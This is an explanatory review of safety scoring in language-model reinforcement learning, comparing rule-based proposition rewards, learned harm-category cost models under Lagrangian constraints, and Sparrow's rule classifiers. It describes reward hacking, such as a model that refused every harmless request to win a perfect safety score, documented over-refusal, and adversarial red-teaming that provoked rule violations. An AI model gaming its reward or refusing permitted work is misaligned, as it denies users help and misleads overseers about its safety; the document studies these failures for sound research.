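# Rule-based and proposition-level safety rewards compared with learned harm-category cost models

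## How reinforcement learning scores the safety of a language model

Chatbot developers train their language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the model to learn which requests to decline and how to decline them, the score must depend partly on safety.

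Developers score safety in two main ways. In the first, people label responses as harmful or harmless, and a separate model, called the cost model, learns to predict those labels for new responses. In the second, developers write a policy that sets out which requests are unsafe and how to answer each kind. A language model then grades each response against the policy by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response contains an apology. Both methods modify an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which handles safety poorly without changes.

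### The training loop

RLHF has three stages, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers that people have written. Next they collect comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. A reward model, usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that gives a single number, learns scores $r$ that reproduce the raters' choices:

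$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If response A scores two points above response B, raters should choose A about 88% of the time. This percentage depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Comparisons alone therefore don't establish a score below which a response counts as unsafe.

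The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the model to make responses that scored better than expected more likely. PPO limits the size of each adjustment. The process then repeats with new prompts. Reinforcement learning papers call the model in training "the policy", which can be confused with a written policy.

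Left alone, this loop tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters' preferences, and a model that drifts far enough from its starting point will find responses that score well because of the imperfections. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

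Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of training, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the "KL penalty" its name. The algorithm estimates it for each token (a word or piece of a word) as the log of the token's probability under the current model minus the log of its probability under the frozen copy. Suppose the current model gives a token probability 0.8 and the copy gives it 0.2. The difference in logs is about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the reward for that token by about 0.14. The reward model usually gives its score only once, at the end of the response.

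The penalty is less common than it was. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, lists recent recipes that drop it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. This is partly because much of today's reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and these are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model. Safety scores mostly come from learned models or graders, so the original reason for the penalty still applies to them.

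### Why one preference score handles safety badly

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second less harmful, so a rater who must pick a single winner has to decide how much each quality counts. When raters ranked the two qualities separately, they agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall ranking. The difference was larger when the researchers spot-checked the labels. They approved at least 90% of the labels from separate rankings but below 80% of those from the single ranking.

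Raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own views. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some raters ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm more highly if they gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to someone in another country. The instructions left this open. A reward model trained on such rankings will score replies higher for including the hotline, and the score won't show that this preference came from the raters.

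The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse everything. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in their evaluation set, while achieving what they call a "perfect" safety score. They traced the problem to the comparison data. Raters had ranked responses to harmless prompts too, but only a third of those prompts included a refusal ranked as bad. Overall, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The safety data caused this problem even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. To fix it, the team added a refusal as a poor response for every harmless prompt and trained again.

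A model over-refuses when it declines a request that it should answer under its written policy. Unbalanced data cannot fully explain this, since *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reject harmless queries even after training on correct safety labels. The best-known case is probably Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 model. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 9* that the model, when asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), declined to help harm "any other living being".

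A high refusal rate does not show that a model is safe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights and measured how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in reply to toxic ones. The two rates had almost no correlation across the models ($r = -0.032$). On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% and gave unsafe answers to 0.16%. A sample of 21 models could miss a weak correlation, but the results for these two are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must refuse more harmless prompts to be safer.

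The strongest current models rarely refuse benign requests, at least on their developers' own tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused none of the benign requests in an evaluation about disordered eating, while 95.64% of its replies to the risky requests were harmless. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate election questions (0.33%). Comparing training methods still requires both the refusal rate on benign requests and the rate of harmless replies to risky ones, because a method can improve either one by worsening the other.

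### One request, two ways of scoring it

Mu and colleagues show how three models they had trained in different ways reply to a user who asks how to kill themselves. None of the replies describes a method. The first sympathises, recommends a mental health professional and gives a US hotline number. The second apologises and advises the user to talk to someone, but doesn't mention professional help. The third apologises, gently suggests a professional and states that it cannot help with the request. Mu and colleagues rate the third reply ideal and the other two "less good".

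A cost model like that of Dai and colleagues would reduce each reply to one number. Their raters check every question-answer pair against 14 harm categories, including self-harm, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The cost model learns from these labels and from rankings of which response is more harmful, and scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. All three replies would presumably score below zero. The model may well rank them, but a reader who sees −2.1 and −3.4 cannot tell whether the worse reply lacked a referral or listed a phone number for the wrong country. Other designs keep a separate cost for each harm category, which gives self-harm its own score but still reduces it to a single number.

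A grader assesses the same replies by checking yes-or-no statements about each one, which Mu and colleagues call propositions. The table shows four propositions that apply to this kind of request, with the answers that the wording of the replies supports.

| Proposition | Wanted answer | Reply with US hotline | Reply without referral | Ideal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | No | No | No | No |
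| Apologises and acknowledges the user's emotional state | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encourages professional help | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Provides specific resources | No | Yes | No | No |

The grader returns a probability of "yes" for each proposition. In their rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues weight these probabilities and a few summary features, then add the weighted total to the score from a helpful-only reward model, which is trained on preferences about helpfulness and no safety data. When a reply loses points, a reader can see which propositions lowered its score.

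This rule would count even the correct local helpline against a reply, which may be a mistake. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, that Claude should point people in distress to helplines, professionals or trusted friends. A banner in the product adds resources for the user's own country. A written rule can be as mistaken as a rater's habit, but people who disagree with the rule can identify the specific line they object to.

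Requests on the same topic can call for different responses. Under the same written policy, a model should refuse to give methods of self-harm but should write a story whose main character dies by suicide. A score based only on topic would penalize both the refusal and the story, and penalizing the story teaches the model to over-refuse.

### Where the signal comes from and how it enters training

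The two approaches differ in the source of the safety signal, which can be a learned harm score or a set of explicit questions, and in how that signal enters training. These two differences are often conflated.

Mu and colleagues use a weighted sum. The model in training maximises

$$r_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's answers and $w_i$ its weight, which stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Harm and helpfulness trade at a set rate of exchange, so a sufficiently helpful response can in principle make up for some harm.

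Dai and colleagues use a constraint. The model maximises expected helpfulness on condition that its expected cost stays below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight on the cost, rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the average is back under it. The rate of exchange therefore moves during training. (The limit applies to the average, so an individual harmful response can still get through.)

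Whether a safety signal comes from harm labels or from a grader's answers to questions, it can enter training either as a constraint or as a weighted term in the reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues compared their constrained method with subtracting the same learned cost from the reward at a fixed weight, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the constrained method. Because the source of the signal was the same throughout, this is evidence about how a signal should enter training, not about whether it should come from harm labels or questions. A developer could also put a grader's answers under a constraint. The published results of *Safe RLHF* and of rule-based rewards differ in both the source of the signal and how it enters training, as well as in base models, prompts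 and raters, so comparing them cannot by itself show which choice was responsible for a difference.

### Three tests for a safety score

One way to compare the sources is to ask whether a person who finds a wrong score can trace it to a label, a question or a weight, and then change that one thing with reasonable effort and without disturbing correct scores. The model that refused everything shows how difficult this can be. Its developers found the cause only after reinforcement learning had finished, and to fix it they had to change the data and train a new reward model.

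The second test is coverage, meaning which harms make the score worse when they occur. The 14 categories of Dai and colleagues range from hate speech to animal abuse. Mu and colleagues cover four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) in a policy that they describe as a simplified example. Counting categories isn't enough to judge coverage, because a score can handle a category well on average and still miss part of it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that 8.99% of Airavata's answers to prompts about mental disability were unsafe, the highest rate for any demographic group in any of their models. An overall toxicity figure would have hidden this weakness. A learned score and a set of questions may also fail quite differently on harms that no list mentions.

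The remaining test is how easily a model can exploit the score during training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to compression, meaning that any practical score gives the same value to many different behaviours, some good and some bad. Training then pushes the model towards whichever is easiest to produce. For example, the faulty reward model of Mu and colleagues scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers, which are far harder to write.

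Exploitation rarely shows up in the reward score, which keeps rising. Lambert describes experiments in which a large reward model stood in for true human preferences and labelled the training data for smaller reward models. When a language model was trained against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large one peaked and then fell. Measuring exploitation therefore requires a second judge that plays no part in the training signal. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic evaluation may make the same errors as the reward, because it reuses the grader's propositions. They therefore also had people judge the responses without knowing which model had written them.

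## Learned cost models for harm categories under Lagrangian constraints

Most work on training against a learned harm score builds on Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues. Its raters consider 14 harm categories, but the method merges these into a single cost before training begins. Giving each category its own cost and limit takes only a small change to the mathematics. It is less clear whether separate costs work better in practice, partly because the best-known experiments use the merged cost.

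### From harm labels to one cost

For each prompt, a language model generates three to six responses. Raters give each response a single safety label covering all 14 categories, then rank the responses in pairs, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings are used to train the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels are used to train the cost model.

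Each record in the cost model's training data contains a prompt, two responses, a label for which response is more harmful, and a sign for each response ($s=+1$ if harmful, $s=-1$ if harmless). It does not include the harm category. The 14 harm categories include both child abuse and "controversial topics, politics", and a response that poses a risk in either category gets the same $+1$. The rankings do little to capture the difference in severity between categories, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

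For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where $C$ is the cost, $y_h$ is the more harmful response of the two and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The pairwise term, on the left, shrinks as the cost of $y_h$ rises above that of $y_l$. The two sign terms shrink as harmful responses move above zero and harmless ones move below it.

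The sign terms fix the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone cannot do. Suppose a harmful reply has a cost of 2 and a refusal has a cost of −1, giving a loss of about 0.49. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the pairwise term unchanged but raises the total loss to about 9.05, because the refusal's cost is now 9, far on the harmful side of zero.

Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of an ordinary safety classifier, trained on the labels without the rankings, as the cost. This improved harmlessness much less than the combined loss did. Without the labels, the algorithm cannot check whether the model meets the cost limit, so the method uses a fixed weight on the cost.

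### The limit and the multiplier

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee that for every response a model might produce, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the model in training, $R$ is the reward model's score and $d$ is a margin that the developers choose. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, which required the average cost to be −3 or lower. If the sign terms alone determined the scores, a cost of −3 would mean roughly a 5% chance that a rater would call the response harmful. But because the limit applies to the average, nine responses at −4 and one at +6 would still meet it exactly.

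A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns this into a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Training alternates between the multiplier and the model:

1. The model generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model and the cost model score each one.
2. The algorithm updates a moving average of the cost and adds $d$. The result, $J$, is positive if the model is over its limit and negative if it is under.
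3. The multiplier changes according to $\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda J$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
4. PPO adjusts the model towards responses with a high value of $(R-\lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops a large multiplier from causing a large step.

The algorithm splits the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, so its overall weight stays constant as $\lambda$ moves.

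In the later rounds $\alpha$ was 0.04. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the model is over its limit by 2, the multiplier rises to about 1.08. If the model is under by 2, it falls to about 0.92. Because $\lambda$ also appears on the right-hand side of the rule, small multipliers change slowly. At $\lambda=0.1$ the same violation adds only 0.0008, about a hundred times less than at $\lambda=1$. A multiplier that has shrunk over a long safe stretch will therefore rise slowly when the model exceeds its limit again.

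### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues experimented in 2023 on Alpaca-7B, a small open model that they chose partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers. They ran the procedure three times, collecting new labels and training a new reward model and a new cost model in each round. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the kinds of prompt that had succeeded.

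Raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head wins, human judges put the final model 364 points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the same kinds of comparison, the gains were 245 and 268 points. Alpaca was a weak model with little safety training, so these results are weak evidence of how much the method would improve a current model.

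The cost model's accuracy at separating harmful from harmless responses in test data fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The drop coincided with the introduction of adversarial prompts. In every round, the model correctly predicted which of two responses raters had ranked as more harmful about three-quarters of the time.

### One multiplier for each category

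The general theory of constrained reinforcement learning, which Dai and colleagues set out before describing their own method, already allows any number of costs. To use it for harm categories, a developer would keep the category labels that Safe RLHF merges and train a cost $C_k$ for each of $K$ categories. Each cost then gets its own limit $b_k$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C_k(x,y)\big]\le b_k\quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,K$$

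The model in training now maximises $R-\sum_k\lambda_k(C_k-b_k)$, with one multiplier per category. The simplest update adds the size of the violation, times a step size, and stops at zero:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha(\bar C_k-b_k)\}$$

where $\bar C_k$ is the latest average cost in category $k$.

The following example uses three categories and invented numbers. Each category accounts for a third of the prompts, and the algorithm measures each category's cost only on that category's prompts. Every limit is 0, every multiplier starts at 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. At first, the model exceeds only the self-harm limit.

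| Step | Hate speech: average cost | New multiplier | Self-harm: average cost | New multiplier | Criminal advice: average cost | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | +0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |

Two possible replies to one self-harm prompt, differing only in reward and self-harm cost, illustrate what the self-harm multiplier does. A detailed but dangerous reply has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1.5. A careful reply has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With the multiplier at 0.5, the dangerous reply scores 2.25 and the careful one 1.5, so training favours the dangerous one. At 0.8 both score 1.8. At 1.0 the careful reply scores 2.0 and the dangerous one 1.5. By the third step the average self-harm cost has dropped below the limit, and the multiplier then starts to fall. Meanwhile the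 hate speech cost, with its multiplier at zero, has risen from −0.8 to −0.4. If it crossed zero, its multiplier would start rising again.

A single merged cost would have hidden the problem. The average cost over all prompts at step 1 is −0.2, which meets the limit, so a single multiplier would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. At that weight, the dangerous reply still has the highest score by a wide margin.

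Separate limits help only if each average is taken over prompts relevant to its harm category. Suppose self-harm prompts make up 2% of the batch, and all the other prompts get a self-harm cost of about −3 because their answers have nothing to do with self-harm. The average over the whole batch is then about −2.9, even though the model exceeds the limit on the self-harm prompts. Limits can also conflict, and if no model can meet all of them at once, at least one multiplier will keep growing.

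### Training with several constraints

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) treats $m$ constraints with $m$ multipliers and proves that the function one minimises to find the best multipliers is convex. A downhill search will therefore not get stuck at a poor setting, however many constraints there are. The proof assumes that some model meets every constraint by some margin. It also applies to choosing an ideal probability distribution over responses. Optimising the parameters of a real neural network is not a convex problem, so practical training loses some of these guarantees.

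*L3Ms* (2024) presents a practical method for handling several constraints. It fine-tunes a language model on example answers while requiring each of several preference rewards to reach its own minimum on average. This removes the need to search by hand for weights that meet the minimums. Its constraints apply to preference rewards, so further evidence would be needed to show that the results hold for harm categories.

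*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026), which constrains individual examples instead of averages, cites two closer extensions of Safe RLHF: Zhang and colleagues (2025) for constraints on multiple costs, and *CAT-DPO* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) for constraints on categories of unsafe content. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *BSO* (2026), several researchers have adapted DPO to safety to avoid the heavy computation of reinforcement learning on newly generated responses. A DPO-based method can distinguish categories without training a cost model for each one.

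*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on several risks, but applies them to an already trained model as it answers. The system gives each response several scores, such as one for unsafety and one for uncertainty, and checks them in order of priority. Depending on which score is the first to exceed its threshold, the system may withhold the response or put a warning before it. Each intervention has a cost with its own budget.

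A budget of this kind can limit something other than harm. In the two-score example Joshi and colleagues use to explain the method, the budget for the unsafety filter limits how often the system refuses to answer. If each refusal counts as 1 and the budget is 0.05 (figures invented here), the algorithm finds the lowest threshold that blocks no more than 5% of responses, then moves on to the next score. In an experiment on the dataset developed from Safe RLHF, with two safety constraints and one on uncertainty, the method kept each risk close to its target. Developers can change such a threshold without retraining anything. Because the model behind the filter does not change, the experiment is not evidence about training.

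Direct evidence on training one cost model per harm category therefore seems scarce compared with the evidence on a single merged cost. As a rough indication, Hounie and colleagues cite four papers as examples of work on the single-cost formulation and one for each extension. Two prominent attempts to improve Safe RLHF also keep its single cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cost model and the multiplier, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test.

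### Does the cost model measure harm?

Pandit and colleagues argue that the pairwise term damages the cost model. When raters rank two harmless responses, the loss falls if the model assigns a higher cost to the one ranked worse, although neither is harmful. Because $k$ responses produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, they also expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels as $k$ grows. In their toy example, one harmless response has a cost of −0.9, and raters always rank a second harmless response as worse. By their calculation, five responses are enough to raise the second one's cost to about +0.1, which counts as harmful.

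The gap in cost between harmless responses is real, but the toy example does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues give. That loss includes both safety labels every time a pair appears, so labels and comparisons grow at the same rate. With one label for each comparison, the second response's cost is −0.45, halfway between the first response's cost and zero. The comparisons keep its cost higher, which leaves less room under a limit on average cost, but at least in this example they don't push it above zero.

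Pandit and colleagues' other complaint is that the cost model reacts to alarming words, which they support with cases and tests. In one case, a writer asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the response says this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this response 0.80, on the harmful side. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

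They also ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from that project's test data. It flagged all 534 harmful responses but also 422 of the 466 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Their own cost model, which they trained on the same project's data for this comparison, was 97.0% accurate.

These results are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 86% that Dai and colleagues reported for a cost model trained on data from all three rounds. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, different examples or a different cut-off. A cost model whose zero point had shifted would make the same errors, flagging every harmful response and most harmless ones, while still ranking responses sensibly. The test shows that this model was far too strict at this cut-off, but not that alarming words were the reason.

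### A two-by-two test

Pandit and colleagues replace both the cost model and the moving multiplier in Safe RLHF. Their cost model is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, with no comparisons. Their penalty is fixed and applies only while the average cost is over the limit. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination of old and new parts and tested all four on JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They evaluated the responses with human judges and with WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group.

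| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, judged by people | Safe and helpful, judged by people | Safe, judged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing the objective alone raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points, to 67.5%, and changing the cost model alone raised it by 14 points, to 71.0%. Making both changes raised it by 34.5 points, which is 10 more than the sum of the separate gains. The test had 200 prompts, so the results of the two single changes differ by only seven responses, too few to show which change matters more. The lead of the full combination is much too large to attribute to chance in the choice of prompts.

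The cause of that lead is less clear, because the two cost models differ in more than their loss. The new model started from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety, while the cost model of Dai and colleagues started from the original LLaMA. The new model's training data also drew on a collection that included 200 jailbreak prompts similar in style to those in JailbreakBench. Dai and colleagues also got worse results with a plain classifier as the cost than with their combined loss, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the comparisons were the main problem.

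The researchers who proposed the new method also trained the Safe RLHF baseline and ran every test. WildGuard gave similar results, which makes biased human judging a less likely explanation, but the baseline could still have been poorly tuned. In a separate comparison on 1,172 of the researchers' own prompts, people preferred the new method's responses for harmlessness 59.5% of the time, counting ties as half. This advantage is clear but much smaller than one might expect from the JailbreakBench figures.

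The definition of safety also matters. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. One response they label unsafe answers a question about a dystopian plot by suggesting that citizens smuggle information in coded messages and works of art. Under a written policy that permits fiction, refusing to answer that question might well count as over-refusal.

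The table compares the original Safe RLHF with the full new method by the number of unsafe responses to the 20 prompts in each category.

| Category | Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 12 | 2 |
| Fraud and deception | 11 | 2 |
| Disinformation | 10 | 2 |
| Privacy | 10 | 2 |
| Sexual and adult content | 10 | 1 |
| Harassment and discrimination | 9 | 3 |
| Expert advice | 8 | 1 |
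| Physical harm | 8 | 1 |
| Government decision-making | 6 | 1 |
| Economic harm | 2 | 2 |
| All categories | 86 | 17 |

Under Safe RLHF, the failure rate ranged from 10% for economic harm to 60% for malware. A limit on one merged cost allows such unevenness, which is the best argument in these results for separate limits. But the new method also used one cost and reduced failures in nine of the ten categories. Much of the unevenness seems to have come from a weak training signal, although small differences mean little with only 20 prompts in each category. Developers who find one category lagging might do better to improve the cost model before adding more multipliers.

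### Allowing for chance

An average cost measured on a sample of responses can fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu and colleagues guard against this by dividing their prompts into two sets. On the training set, they use a pessimistic constraint that requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit. They then run the trained model on the held-out prompts and use Student's t-test to calculate an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers may go back to the base model.

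Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 0 and the average cost on the held-out prompts is −0.2, with a standard deviation of 3. The developers accept a 10% chance of passing a model whose true average cost is over the limit. With 400 held-out prompts, the upper confidence bound on the average cost is about −0.01, and the model just passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is about +0.19, and the model fails even though its measured average is the same.

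In 30 training runs with a small Qwen model, every candidate passed the test and stayed within the limit on a larger set of prompts. Thirty is about the smallest number of clean runs that could support the promised failure rate of 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF at five limits, from 0 down to −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran each comparison only once. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated their method's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

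The guarantee covers the learned cost, on prompts drawn from the same distribution as the held-out set. If the cost model wrongly scores a response as harmless, the test counts it as harmless too, so a model that has learned to exploit the cost model will pass as easily as a safe one. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the sign terms that Dai and colleagues use. A cost of zero therefore has no fixed relation to what raters would call harmful, and a model can pass with high statistical confidence and still give answers that most raters would mark unsafe.

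## Rules and error types judged by people

In Safe RLHF, raters give each response one safety label. Raters for two slightly older systems answered narrower questions. For Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind built in 2022, they judged whether a conversation broke one particular rule. For fine-grained RLHF, a 2023 method, they marked which part of an answer contained which kind of error. Both projects trained models to predict these judgements and used the predictions as rewards. They are still relevant because they compared narrow judgements directly with a broad one, although the chatbots are long obsolete and developers now give much of this judging to language models.

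### Twenty-three rules and one classifier

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Eighteen target stereotypes, hate and harassment, pretending to be human, and misinformation, with separate rules for medical, legal and financial advice. A typical rule is "Do not make statements which are threatening." Four more concern helpfulness, such as staying on topic, and the last is a catch-all against harmful statements. Because the base model, Chinchilla, seldom produced harmful language unless a user pushed it, the researchers drew the harm rules from published surveys of risks rather than from failures they had seen. They kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand on its own and did not try to make the list complete.

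Because violations were rare, the team had people provoke them. Each participant saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it in conversation, and then rated the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team discarded the "unsure" ratings. It collected 14,576 of these conversations.

A single classifier, fine-tuned from Chinchilla, learned to predict the ratings for every rule. Its input is the conversation followed by a yes-or-no question that quotes one rule and asks whether Sparrow followed it. The probability of "yes" is the score for that rule. Since the rule is part of the input, training examples for one rule can help the classifier judge another. A developer can also ask about a new rule by typing it in, though the classifier may judge an unfamiliar rule badly. Because the rule comes after the conversation, the network can process the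 conversation once and reuse that computation for all 23 questions.

Although the questions were narrow, Sparrow received a single reward at the end of each response during reinforcement learning. This reward combined a preference score, the average of the rule scores, a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting.

### Which rules held under probing

Participants got the finished Sparrow chatbot to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations. The test used the 18 specific rules, so the figure does not cover harms outside that list. The figure reflects both Sparrow's training and a selection step, in which Sparrow generates eight candidate responses and shows the one that the reward models score highest.

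When Glaese and colleagues trained a model only on preference scores, people liked its responses much more than the base model's, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts. Doing both gave the lowest violation rate.

Sparrow's compliance did not improve for five rules, those against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The researchers suggest several reasons. Sparrow could search the web, and it often found convincing pages to support medical claims or stereotypes. The team had also collected less data on some rules to protect raters from distressing material. Many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke them.

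The shortage of data is the least convincing of these explanations. The table shows how many ratings the classifier learned from and roughly how many of those recorded a violation.

| Rule | Ratings | Violation rate | Violations (approx.) | Among the five that did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | 222 | Yes |
| No legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | 82 | Yes |
| No insults | 562 | 14% | 79 | Yes |
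| No stereotypes | 546 | 14% | 76 | Yes |
| No microaggressions | 515 | 10% | 52 | Yes |
| No threats | 517 | 9% | 47 | No |
| No sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | 37 | No |

The classifier was trained on more violations of the medical rule than of the rules against threats and sexual aggression combined. Other explanations fit the advice rules better. A specific answer to a medical question looks helpful, especially when a web page supports it, so the preference score favors answers that the rule forbids. The reward also averages the rules, so breaking just one lowers it only slightly. For microaggressions, the labels may be the problem, since people who rated the same conversations had low agreement on that rule.

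Some harms appear only across many conversations. A chatbot might never state a stereotype and still mention few women when users ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues tested for this with questions that a model can answer in line with a stereotype or against it. On their scale, 0 means an even balance and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10 on one set of questions about occupations and gender. On another set, where the right answer was "I don't know", it rose from 0.05 to 0.10. Much of the second increase seems to have come from the trained model abstaining less often. Raters can't detect this kind of bias by checking one conversation against the stereotype rule or by labeling one response for harm.

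### One broad question or many narrow ones

In a separate experiment, Glaese and colleagues compared the specific rules with a single general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations with the base model. Participants tried to make the model break one specific rule in about half of the conversations and the general rule in the rest, with the specific harm rules listed as examples of the general one. Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules, with two people checking each rule.

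People who targeted a specific rule were more likely to produce a violation of it than people given the general rule. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which participants rarely thought to try under the general rule even though it was on their list. A developer whose classifier lacks examples of one harm can therefore ask raters to target that harm.

Raters also agreed more about specific rules than about the general question. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. To compare the two approaches, they counted a conversation as harmful if a rater said that it broke any specific harm rule. Agreement was then 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59), compared with 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) when raters answered the general question about the same conversations.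 The intervals do not overlap. Even 0.53 is modest, so breaking the judgement into rules removed only part of the disagreement.

The last comparison comes closest to testing proposition-level scoring against a single learned harm score. The team trained two classifiers on the same 70% of the 538 conversations that targeted specific rules. One took each rule together with the conversation as input, as Sparrow's classifier does, and its overall score was the highest violation probability for any rule. The other was trained on only the conversations and labels for whether they broke any rule. On the remaining conversations, the rule-based classifier ranked a random violation above a random clean conversation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general one. With half the training data, the general classifier fell to 69%, while the rule-based one reached 81%, still above the general classifier's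 result with all the data.

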